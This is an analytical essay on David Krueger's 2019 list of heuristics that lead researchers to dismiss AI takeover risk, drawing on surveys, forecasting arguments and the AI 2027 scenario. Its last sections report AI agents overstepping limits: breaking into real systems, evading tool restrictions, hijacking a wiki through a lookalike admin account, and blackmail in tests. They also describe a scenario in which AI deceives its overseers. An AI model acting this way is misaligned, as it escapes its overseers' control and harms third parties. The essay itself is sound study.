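# David Krueger's "A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails"

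## What the 2019 post argues

*A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails* is a short blog post that David Krueger, then a doctoral student in machine learning, published in December 2019 on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites. Krueger took seriously the warnings that AI might destroy humanity, and he wanted to explain why machine learning researchers gave them so little thought. He argued that a sensible person could dismiss the warnings without study because they fail several heuristics, which are rules of thumb that are right often enough to use when a full examination would take too much effort.

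These researchers were Krueger's colleagues. He completed his doctorate at the Université de Montréal in 2021, two years after the post, with the thesis *AI Alignment and Generalization in Deep Learning*. Mila, the Quebec AI institute where he did his graduate work, lists the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio among the people he worked with there. He later became an assistant professor at Cambridge and research director at the UK AI Security Institute. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which appointed him to a research chair in 2025, describes his work as reducing the risk of human extinction from AI.

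"X-risk" is short for existential risk, which Joe Carlsmith, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, explained in a talk as the risk of an event that could destroy humanity's entire future and potential. That covers extinction and any comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Krueger tended to use the term for extinction alone, and the post deals with one route to it, AI takeover, in which AI systems escape human control and end up deciding the future. Deliberate misuse of AI is a separate danger, which Krueger thought many or most researchers already accepted. Gradual disempowerment is another, in which humans slowly lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues later contrasted it with abrupt takeover in a paper that Mila lists among Krueger's publications.

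### The eight heuristics

A claim "fails" a heuristic when the rule of thumb counts against it. Krueger wrote the entries in the voice of someone who has barely met the arguments about takeover, so none of them states his own opinion. In the post's order, this imagined sceptic objects that:

1. Outsiders raise the alarm, people like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, and experts do not.
2. Luddites have a poor track record: every new technology had its prophets of doom, and the world got better.
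3. Nobody offers a concrete threat model, an account of how the harm would come about, step by step.
4. The idea comes straight out of science fiction.
5. No empirical test could show the belief to be false.
6. The prediction is too extreme, and reality tends to be more mundane.
7. Nothing in the sceptic's own experience supports it, since the systems they train are "dumb as doorknobs".
8. The danger is too far off for anyone to anticipate the specific problems.

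Krueger inserted the third entry after publication and marked it "ETA", for "edited to add". It includes a jab about whether the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI that ruins the world because its only goal is to make paperclips, is the best example anyone can offer. He called the list incomplete and asked readers for more.

### The case for not looking

The argument begins with researchers' limited time. Many people want a researcher's time for many causes, and reading the papers to find out whether they are worth reading already uses some of it. Researchers therefore have to screen causes before studying them, and Krueger holds that this screening must rely on heuristics.

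Screening a claim means taking what forecasters call the outside view, judging it by how often similar past claims proved right, without examining its reasoning. Those past claims are its reference class. Taking the inside view means examining the reasoning and evidence directly. The entry about Luddites is the plainest example of the outside view. Its reference class is past alarms about new technology, most of which came to nothing, and a person can apply it in seconds without knowing anything about AI.

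Krueger's next premise is that the heuristics on his list are generally "powerful and accurate", and that the case for takeover seems to fail many of them. At first glance, its proponents can look like flat-earth theorists. He was therefore "ambivalent" about whether researchers who had seen only a few headlines about Musk had any obligation to consider the case. This conclusion leaves open whether takeover is likely.

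He mentions two further hazards of considering such an argument. One is privileging the hypothesis, which means seriously considering a possibility before any evidence favors it over the alternatives. Suppose a detective with no leads, in a city of a million people, starts by asking whether one particular baker did it. Even if the detective questions the baker fairly, starting there was a mistake because nothing justified it. People can imagine many ways for the world to end. A researcher who spends a week on rogue AI has singled it out from the rest, and thinking about something for a week tends to make it feel more probable.

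The other hazard is Pascal's mugging, in which someone is moved to act by a tiny probability of an enormous stake. In the thought experiment behind the name, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward tomorrow. You are nearly certain that this is a lie. But if you weigh choices by expected value, multiplying each outcome's value by its probability, a large enough promise outweighs the wallet, and the stranger can name any figure. Extinction is a stake of this kind. A one-in-a-billion chance of saving eight billion lives has an expected value of eight lives, which is a lot to weigh against an afternoon's reading. Anyone who accepts this reasoning once will have to accept it from the next stranger too, so a policy of refusing such bargains unheard starts to look sensible.

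Krueger argued that researchers should still consider the case when someone they respect, or know personally, presents it well. This exception fits the logic of screening, since a trusted person's endorsement is evidence about quality and takes little effort to get. But it also makes a researcher's duty to listen depend on who their friends are, which is awkward if the aim is to find out what is true.

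Krueger closed by cautioning that many of the reactions on the list indicate "significant misunderstandings" of what people working on the problem believe, and that some get facts wrong. He wrote that a number of experts had voiced concern, and that a significant portion of the research community seemed to find the concern at least somewhat plausible and important. He did not answer the eight entries individually. He called the heuristics good while also suggesting that some of their premises are false. These claims are compatible, because a rule such as "discount alarms that no expert shares" may be excellent even when the person applying it is mistaken about what experts believe.

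### What a good filter misses

An example with invented numbers illustrates how much the screening argument can establish. Suppose a researcher hears 1,010 alarms about new dangers over a career, and 10 of them are well-founded. The researcher's heuristics together let through 8 of the well-founded alarms and 50 of the 1,000 unfounded ones.

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound alarms | 8 | 2 | 10 |
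| Unsound alarms | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| All alarms | 58 | 952 | 1,010 |

This filter works very well. About 14% of the alarms that pass are sound, compared with 1% at the start, so the researcher finds a sound one for every seven or so studied. Only 2 of the 952 that fail are sound, so rejecting them unread is right 99.8% of the time, and reading them all would take 476 investigations for each sound alarm found. But only the inside view could distinguish those two from the other 950, because the filter's results look the same for all of them.

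Whether 0.2% is small enough to ignore depends on how bad it would be to miss a real danger. It clearly is for most alarms, but it may not be for one about extinction, and people do buy insurance against odds of about that size. The argument that the stakes are so large that you must look anyway is also used in Pascal's mugging. But suspicion of a mugging is properly reserved for odds like one in a billion, which are far smaller than a one in 500 chance that an argument is sound.

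The example also assumes that the filter works as well on this alarm as on alarms in general. Suppose instead that the alarm is of a kind the filter handles poorly, such as warnings about unprecedented things, and that 9 of every 10 sound alarms of this kind fail, along with 950 of every 1,000 unsound ones. Failure then lowers the chance that the alarm is sound only from 0.99% to 0.94%. Even a true warning about AI takeover, given decades ahead, would have sounded extreme and lacked a decisive test. So the weight of a failed heuristic depends on how often true warnings of the same sort would fail it, which has to be worked out separately for each heuristic. The eight failures are also not independent. A claim about the distant future will usually be both hard to test and remote from anyone's experience, so counting each failure in full counts much the same fact several times.

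### The companion post

Krueger explained in a comment under the list that he had pushed it out because it would be good to link to from another post, *What I talk about when I talk about AI x-risk*, and that he still wanted to make at least two improvements. According to LessWrong's archive, the other post went up at 6:20 pm on 2 December 2019 and the list followed at 7:26 pm.

In the companion post, Krueger estimated that he had spent 100 to 400 hours discussing AI x-risk with machine learning researchers during his master's and doctoral studies. He attributed their rejection of it mostly to a combination of causes. Some misunderstood the key claims, believing for instance that the case depends on advanced AI arriving soon or improving very suddenly. Others did not know the arguments behind the claims, such as instrumental convergence, which holds that AI systems with very different final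 goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as self-preservation. There were also philosophical differences. Some researchers felt unable or unwilling to reason with probabilities and expected value, put little value on future lives, or assumed without much examination that "real problems" must always come before hypothetical ones. Krueger suspected that many also underestimated how much support the concern had among their peers, but he was less sure of this because people do not like to be seen taking their opinions from others.

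Krueger thought all of these involved one mental move, "outright rejection", which he traced to the failed heuristics. Researchers would grant that takeover was possible, then treat its probability as zero plus epsilon, too small to require any thought or action. In his larger account, the list describes what happens before researchers consider the arguments.

His remedy was to claim less and to claim it more clearly. He reduced the case to three claims:

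- Building advanced AI makes human extinction more likely, and the increase is "non-trivial", for example 1%. His reasons were Goodhart's law (a measure stops being a good guide once someone optimises for it), instrumental goals, and trade-offs between safety and performance.
- Reducing the risk requires knowing how to build safe systems, having justified confidence that one knows it, and preventing people from building unsafe ones.
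- The work is an ethical priority, because it is high in impact, neglected, and challenging but tractable.

Krueger uses the 1% figure to avoid Pascal's mugging, since 1% is not a tiny probability. One commenter argued that even the best-calibrated forecasters probably cannot tell 1% from 0.1%, and that most people cannot tell it from 0.00001%. Another answered that any probability in that range would still justify more research. Krueger replied that he had meant more than 1%, and had used the number only to illustrate "non-trivial". The objection seems to me to apply as much to arguments about any other rare catastrophe, but it does expose a weakness in this one, because calculation alone cannot show that the case is not a Pascal's mugging if nobody can distinguish these probabilities.

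Krueger tested the outline in November 2019 at the Pan-Canadian Self-Organizing Conference on Machine Learning, a two-day meeting at Mila where participants set the agenda. About 30 people expressed interest in his session, but only three came, and he admitted he hadn't learned much from so small a group. Of the outline's three claims, the one about extinction risk had the least support. A key sticking point was the lack of a highly plausible concrete scenario, a complaint he later added to the list as its third entry. The phrase "ethical priority" alarmed attendees until he compared it to calling climate change an ethical priority.

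### Had researchers studied the case?

The post opens by suggesting that researchers reject AI x-risk partly because they "haven't given it the time of day". Krueger based this on many hours of his own conversations, but the people he spoke to were probably not a representative sample. The closest thing to a direct test is a survey of 111 AI experts that Severin Field reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* (2025). Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about 10% responded. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

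Many of the experts in Field's survey did not know basic AI safety terms. For instrumental convergence, 63% had at most heard the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. The share who had at most heard the name was 58% for scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) and 33% even for the alignment problem (the challenge of making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests). By comparison, 41% had at most heard of Markov random fields, a specialised but standard topic in machine learning, so some of the gap is ordinary specialisation. Not knowing a term also does not always mean not knowing the idea, since 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI.

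Respondents who were more familiar with AI safety concepts tended to be more concerned. Among those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, against 41% of the others. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a weaker link to concern. Its correlation with agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement with the premises. The figures are consistent with that, but they are equally consistent with Krueger's screening argument, in which scepticism causes the unfamiliarity because people who find the idea implausible at first glance do not go on to read about it and never learn the terms. The safety researchers in the sample, who know the terms and worry more,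 would also produce some of the correlation by themselves.

Field's survey included a small experiment in which each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings, including an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article on AI that did not mention existential risk. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but too little to establish that the readings had any effect. If ignorance were the only reason respondents weren't more concerned, one might have expected a larger shift. However, a text that takes under five minutes to read is a small intervention, and only 87 respondents got past that stage of the survey.

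The respondents were also less dismissive than the researchers Krueger had described. 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought such risks were overstated and 42% thought human-level or better AI was too far away to be worth worrying about. The response rate was 10%, so people already interested in the subject may well be over-represented, in which case true familiarity would be even lower. No comparable measurement exists for 2019.

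People can agree that somebody should be concerned and still do nothing. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains this inaction differently from Krueger. According to the essay, most people in the field have an implicit sense that things go well by default and that nothing needs to change until overwhelming evidence arrives, rather than a confident view that AI will go well. This too is one observer's impression. If it is right, many researchers never applied a heuristic to the case for takeover, and answering the eight objections would not by itself have changed what they did.

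## Heuristics about who gives the warning and how it sounds

Four of the eight heuristics concern the people who give the warning and the kind of claim they make. Each depends on a premise that anyone can check.

### Outsiders, not experts

The imagined sceptic in Krueger's post says that only non-experts voice the concern. This is a good rule of thumb, because people who work on a technology usually learn of its dangers before the public does. If none of them is worried, the outsiders have probably misunderstood something.

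But some of the experts were already worried in 2019. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has surveyed researchers who publish at top AI conferences. According to its *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the median respondent has always given at least a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. The first survey was one of the most discussed scientific papers of 2017, so a sceptic in 2019 could easily have found this out.

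AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in 2026, presents the results of the 2024 survey. The blogger Scott Alexander summarised them in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), an essay on the motives behind AI warnings. He reports that 72% of respondents wanted safety research to have higher priority, and that over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it in a "similarly permanent and severe" state of powerlessness. The median estimate was therefore at least 10%. In 2023 it was 5% on most versions of the question and 10% on one, so concern may have grown, but a difference in wording could also explain the gap.

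Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, thinks such numbers are misleading. He declined to take the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He told the reporter for Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that someone will eventually build a machine that outperforms humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He also doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the questions didn't specify how extinction would happen.

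Dietterich's point about assumptions does not apply to every question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes in full one of the 2023 questions, which asked only about "future AI advances". The median answer was 5%, and the mean was 16.2% because some respondents gave much higher figures.

Alarmed researchers may also have been keener to respond. Self-selection can matter enormously. The audience at the Harvard event in that paper's title gave a median of about 50% before the event began. AI Impacts guarded against this by not mentioning risk in the invitation, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as everyone else, 5%. This is good evidence that committed worriers did not produce the result, but it also supports Dietterich's other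 complaint, since people who have barely thought about a question are not answering it from expertise.

Researchers seemed much less alarmed in another survey. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked 4,260 researchers to name the one thing that most worried them about AI (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Only 3% named existential risk and 4% alignment and control, while 11% named malicious use. In a separate question, 87% said AI's benefits at least matched its risks. AI Impacts objects that the response rate was only 4%, compared with 15% for its own 2023 survey. O'Donovan and colleagues put it at 7.6%, counting everyone who started the questionnaire.

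The two sets of results are compatible, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about fraud happening now. Even so, a person who firmly believed that 10% figure would probably name extinction first, so many of the people who gave high probabilities likely hold them loosely. Their answers still defeat the heuristic, which applies only if experts are unworried, but they are weak evidence about how large the danger is.

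### When the insiders give the warning

By 2026 many of the people building AI systems were giving the warning themselves. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes "a real risk" that capabilities will outrun anyone's ability to understand or control them. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces a post in which he added that this was "not a marketing stunt". Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had left OpenAI in 2021, then said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over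 self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) described a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop work on the most advanced systems.

Coxon had reason to deny the marketing charge, because suspicion had moved from outsiders to insiders. The science writer Philip Ball (2026) makes a careful version of the charge in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. He accepts that Coxon and others are sincere, but objects that journalists treat employees of AI companies as authorities without asking how they reached their conclusions. One Anthropic researcher's estimate of a greater than 10% chance of extinction within a decade seemed to him "plucked out of thin air". He adds that alarm can help sell a product, since one that could end civilisation must be powerful. He also cites Jack Stilgoe,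 a co-author of the O'Donovan survey, for the view that alarm may provide a smokescreen for present harms such as fraud and deepfakes. In October Ball went further in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, arguing that the industry had been allowed to set the terms of the debate, drawing on a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines.

Alexander's essay appeared a week later and addressed cruder versions of the charge, in which companies talk about extinction to raise their share price, distract from nearer harms or get regulators to shut out competitors. He replied that experts outside the companies are just as worried, citing the 2024 survey, most of whose respondents were academics. He also showed that some company leaders held these views long before they had anything to sell. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was debating the risk from superintelligence in October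 2013, when he did not work in technology. Daniel Kokotajlo risked $2 million in equity when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a clause forbidding criticism of the company.

This is convincing about motive, but Ball had already granted that the warners were sincere. The dates are a better answer to his claim about the industry, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, as Ball mentions, and Anthropic did not exist until 2021. Ball's point about reliability still holds, because sincere people who know each other can share a mistake. The document that Alexander uses to date Amodei's concern records a discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on the subject. Several of the best-known warners have been talking to one another for over a decade, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent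 judgements.

Anyone who uses both forms of the heuristic will dismiss outsiders for lacking knowledge and insiders for having an interest, which leaves almost nobody who could give a warning worth hearing. A better rule would give most weight to people who know the field and gain least by speaking. That favours academics and people who gave something up by resigning over chief executives. It also affects how much weight to give sceptics such as Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and who now runs an AI company that Alexander values at $3 billion.

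### The Luddites' track record

The sceptic's next objection is that every new technology had its doomsday prophets, and the world got better anyway. Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher who co-founded Google Brain, made this argument in a letter to his readers, *Existential Risk?* (Ng, 2023), shortly after Hinton, Bengio and others signed a statement that placed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He endorsed the investor Marc Andreessen's observation that a predictable moral panic greets each new technology. To Ng, the fears about AI felt similar to old ones collected on the website Pessimists Archive, such as the fears that elevators would cause brain fever, that recorded sound would harm babies, and that the car was a "devil wagon".

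Ng also conceded that this wave was more intense and had "buy-in from prominent scientists". He respected some of those scientists, so he felt obliged to keep an open mind and arranged to talk with people who might explain the danger to him. Krueger had recommended making this exception to screening.

The heuristic is normally sound because alarms are easy to raise and people dislike unfamiliar things. How much it should count depends on which past alarms we compare against. A website of fears that now look foolish will leave out asbestos and leaded petrol, where the people who raised the alarm were right. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 alleged false alarms about health or the environment for the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013). They judged that only four were clear examples of regulators acting against something harmless. Most of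 the others turned out to be real risks, open questions, alarms that regulators had never acted on, or trade-offs between one risk and another. Many of the 88 were never settled, so this does not mean that 95% of alarms are true, but it does show that lists of famous false alarms need checking.

Brain fever and asbestos have little in common with AI takeover. Predictions of human extinction are a closer reference class, and every one whose date has passed has failed. But if one had come true, no one would have survived to record it. Suppose ten past warnings each had a 50% chance of coming true. The chance of surviving all ten would have been about one in a thousand, yet anyone alive to check would find ten failures. They would find the same if each warning had had a 0.1% chance. We can therefore learn little from the failures alone about how dangerous the threats were, although philosophers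 disagree about whether our survival should count as some evidence of safety.

A sceptic can get around this problem by asking why the earlier predictions failed. In 1910 some people feared that the tail of Halley's comet would poison the atmosphere. The tail was far too thin to harm anyone, so humanity did not survive by luck. If most past predictions of doom relied on mechanisms this weak, that is evidence that people who predict the end of the world tend to reason badly, and it justifies starting from a low probability. But to gather that evidence, the sceptic has to examine each mechanism, which means taking the inside view that the heuristic was supposed to make unnecessary.

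### Straight out of science fiction

The sceptic says that this concern came from Hollywood, not from AI researchers, and that filmmakers choose premises to entertain. This heuristic is sensible, because a vivid story makes an event feel more likely without providing any evidence for it, and a writer who needs a villain has no reason to care whether the villain is feasible. The association with films still influences researchers. One of O'Donovan's respondents denied being worried about a "HAL9000-like or SkyNet-like scenario", referring to the murderous computers in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and the *Terminator* films.

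The historical claim is wrong. A commenter on Krueger's post quoted I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. Good wrote in 1959 that intelligent machines might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be "to give them the aim of serving human beings". *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) summarizes a later paper in which Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would be the last invention humans need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

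In a 1951 talk, Turing said that we should expect machines to take control at some stage, and he referred his listeners to *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's satirical novel of 1872. So the sceptic is partly right, since a novelist did reach the idea before the computer scientists. But scientists also influenced fiction, as when Good advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001*. Vernor Vinge, whose 1993 essay warned of the "physical extinction of the human race", was both a computer scientist and a science fiction writer.

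Scientists' early belief in the idea does not make it well founded. Burden calls most of the thinking before 2000 extremely speculative. The astronomer Martin Rees placed Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil at the edge of "the visionary fringe", or beyond it. Burden considers Rees's scepticism reasonable given how little formal theory or observation existed then. In Burden's account, the concern became a research subject only after 2000, when writers such as Yudkowsky and Bostrom began to analyse AI systems as agents that pursue goals.

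An idea's appearance in fiction is very weak evidence about whether it is feasible. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932 and conceived of the nuclear chain reaction the following year. Wells also wrote about a time machine, and nobody has built one. The difference between the two lay in the physics, which readers could not have learned from the novels. The useful part of the heuristic is its warning to people who first met the idea of AI x-risk in a film. They should ask how worried they would be if they had never seen it.

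Calling AI x-risk science fiction is much less likely to end a conversation than it once was. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) described AI escaping human control as "once the stuff of science fiction" and now a more pressing concern. They reported a poll in which about eight in ten American adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. This is weak evidence that the danger is real, since science fiction films may have shaped the public's views too.

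### Too extreme

The last of the four objections is that extreme predictions deserve suspicion because reality tends to be more mundane. This is right as a starting point. Most years resemble the year before, so a claim that humanity will lose control of its future should begin with a low probability.

The mistake is to treat a low starting probability as a final answer. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, multiplies the prior odds that a claim is true by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. If someone starts by giving takeover one chance in 10,000, evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 100 would raise this to 1%, Krueger's example of a "non-trivial" risk. Reaching 10% would take a ratio of about 1,100. A single observation will rarely be that strong, but three independent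 ones with a ratio of 10 each would raise the probability to about 9%. If the starting probability is zero, no evidence can raise it. The outright rejection that Krueger met among his colleagues was in practice close to that position.

One way to tell caution from a refusal to be persuaded is to ask sceptics what would change their minds. A reasonable answer would name evidence that is much more likely if takeover is a real danger, such as AI systems that work around their developers' restrictions in ordinary use with the safeguards on, or supervision methods that fail more often as systems become more capable. If systems became easier to control as they improved, the probability of takeover should fall.

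Interpreting a particular event can be harder. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, he pointed to an OpenAI model that had escaped a supposedly sealed test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Ball was unimpressed and relayed the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's explanation: the usual safeguards against hacking were off, the engineers had accidentally left a route to the internet, and they could have switched the model off if they had been watching. Careless security is common whether or not takeover is a danger, so on Mitchell's account the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the incident should change few minds. Her account explains how the model was able to get out but not why it used the route, and anyone who finds that second question more telling will assign a higher ratio.

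The heuristic should also apply to extremely optimistic predictions. Kurzweil predicted that the 21st century would bring 20,000 years' worth of technological progress, and Ball notes that Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, has forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade. Takeover sounds extreme largely because it assumes that machines will surpass people at nearly everything, and the boldest optimists tend to share that premise. Someone who accepts it when predicting cures cannot reject takeover merely for being extreme, and has to argue that people will be able to control such machines.

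## Heuristics about evidence, experience and timing

The other four heuristics concern whether anyone can explain the danger, test for it or say when it might arrive. They are harder to answer than the complaints about Luddites and Hollywood. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, still found all four compelling after studying the arguments.

### No concrete threat model

The sceptic says that a hypothetical problem is much less likely to happen if the person raising it cannot explain how it would. This is usually right. An engineer who thinks a bridge is unsafe can normally name the part that will fail, and someone who cannot name one has probably not thought it through. A danger that nobody has explained is also hard to guard against.

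Krueger's sceptic then asks whether the paperclip maximizer is the best anyone can do. Nick Bostrom introduced this thought experiment in 2003. A superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible would resist being switched off, because then it would make fewer paperclips, and it would eventually turn everything within reach into paperclips, including people. Bostrom's point was that a machine with great power and a goal that leaves out what people value would be dangerous even without malice. The story is a poor threat model because it begins with the machine already all-powerful. It doesn't explain who built the machine, why they gave it that goal, or why nobody stopped it. Bostrom did not intend it as a forecast, but the few people who came to Krueger's conference session in 2019 wanted a concrete scenario, which the story didn't give them.

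The best-known attempt to supply one came in April 2025 from Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*. Their story runs roughly as follows:

1. An imaginary American company, OpenBrain, trains AI agents chiefly to speed up its own AI research.
2. Early in 2027 China steals one of its models. Each country now fears that slowing down would hand the lead to the other.
3. By March the company's AI writes code better than any human. By September a successor, Agent-4, outperforms its human researchers, who struggle to follow its work.
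4. Training has rewarded Agent-4 for succeeding and for looking honest, and it has acquired goals that nobody intended. Staff find evidence that it is deceiving them.
5. A committee must choose between pausing and racing on. If it races, Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4, the government and the military give that successor more and more authority, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

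In the other ending, the committee pauses and the company switches to models whose reasoning people can read. Humans keep control, though a few of them hold enormous power.

Unlike the paperclip story, this one explains why people build the dangerous system and why they don't stop. But each added detail makes a story easier to picture and less likely to come true. If a story has eight steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the earlier ones, the whole story has about a 17% chance of happening. People often judge the more detailed story to be more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations, and another group how likely it was that this would happen along with a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave the higher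 probability, although the two events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone.

Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, acknowledges the trade-off in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He says vague statements are more likely to be true, but working through the details produces specific hypotheses, which can be valuable even when a particular one is unlikely.

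The risk of AI takeover can be substantial even if each story of how it would happen is improbable, because it could happen in many ways. Ten mutually exclusive routes with a 2% chance each would add up to 20%. Eliezer Yudkowsky has long compared this to chess, where you can be confident that a grandmaster will beat a beginner without being able to predict the moves. The comparison assumes that AI would be far more capable than us and would act against us, which are the points in dispute.

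The early part of the scenario has held up fairly well. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, an estimate they later revised to about 75%, and that most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule. They were grading their own work, and these predictions were mainly about what AI would be able to do. The takeover is set in 2027 and later, so it can't be graded yet.

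Companies also write threat models now. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a long chapter on misalignment that sets out specific pathways to harm and assesses the risk from each. Sceptics can no longer say that nobody has explained how the harm could happen. They can still argue that none of the explanations is likely, but they would have to dispute particular steps rather than rely on a heuristic.

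### Not empirically testable

The sceptic says that nothing could falsify the belief that AI will kill us all, that it is "purely a matter of faith", and that such beliefs have a poor record. Distrusting such beliefs is a good heuristic because evidence cannot correct a belief that fits every possible observation. Someone who expects a takeover can always say it hasn't happened yet.

A commenter on a copy of Krueger's list on the Effective Altruism Forum thought this objection combined two rules. The first is to work on problems with quick feedback, because people do better work when they soon find out whether they were wrong. A problem that allows only one attempt and has no clear theory behind it cannot provide quick feedback, which had kept the commenter out of AI safety for years. The second rule is to trust only claims that someone has verified.

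The rule about feedback was a strong objection in 2019, when safety researchers mostly had to reason about systems that did not exist. It is weaker now because they can study failures in existing systems. Researchers at Anthropic have collected cases of agents altering records, hiding a code change and coaching a human stand-in. They wanted "concrete anchor points" for abstract threat models, so that developers could measure similar failures and build safeguards against them. In earlier tests, leading models resorted to blackmail in invented scenarios, and the company has since reported substantial progress in reducing misbehaviour in those tests.

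Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that it is hard to tell whether the improvement is real or training has merely taught models to do well on alignment tests. She calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent", with no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Researchers also cannot practise on the case that matters most, because if a system capable of taking over did so, they would not get another try.

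The rule about verification is much worse, because it is no use for claims about the future or claims that would be disastrous to test. In the commenter's example, from the biblical story of Passover, someone who hears that lamb's blood on the door tonight will save their child has to decide before finding out whether it works. Nobody has verified that people can control machines more capable than themselves either, so a person who trusted only verified claims would have no opinion about takeover rather than dismiss it.

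Engineers face the same difficulty with nuclear reactors. They estimate the likelihood of a meltdown without causing one, by testing pumps and valves and working out how failures could combine. We can similarly observe whether AI systems take actions their developers did not intend, whether they work around restrictions, and whether anyone notices.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes four kinds of unintended actions by its model Claude. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

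Cybersecurity tests produced worse incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the tests were misconfigured. These cases are hard to interpret because a model that believes its targets are imaginary has less reason to hold back. A critic quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) says that the company told Congress such incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration rather than as evidence of misaligned goals, and that it later walked this back.

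The UK AI Security Institute had switched internet access on deliberately, so misconfiguration does not explain what happened in its test. It asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with the usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while solving tasks. They made an account that looked like the administrator's by replacing one letter with a Cyrillic lookalike.

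Moody (2026), whose *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* is the source of the wiki story, objects that "rogue" is an unhelpful anthropomorphism. The word does suggest a rebellion, which these accounts do not describe. The systems seem to have been working on tasks that people had set them, and nothing here shows a lasting plan to gain power. But the argument for takeover depends on systems overriding restrictions that get in the way of a task, rather than on rebellion, and these incidents are small examples of that. They are good evidence that developers do not reliably get the behaviour they want, but much weaker evidence about whether a system could resist a determined effort to correct it, or would try to.

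The incidents also appear to be rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe as the four break-ins. This is somewhat reassuring, although in most of those transcripts the model probably had no opportunity to break in, and an earlier search had missed one of the four.

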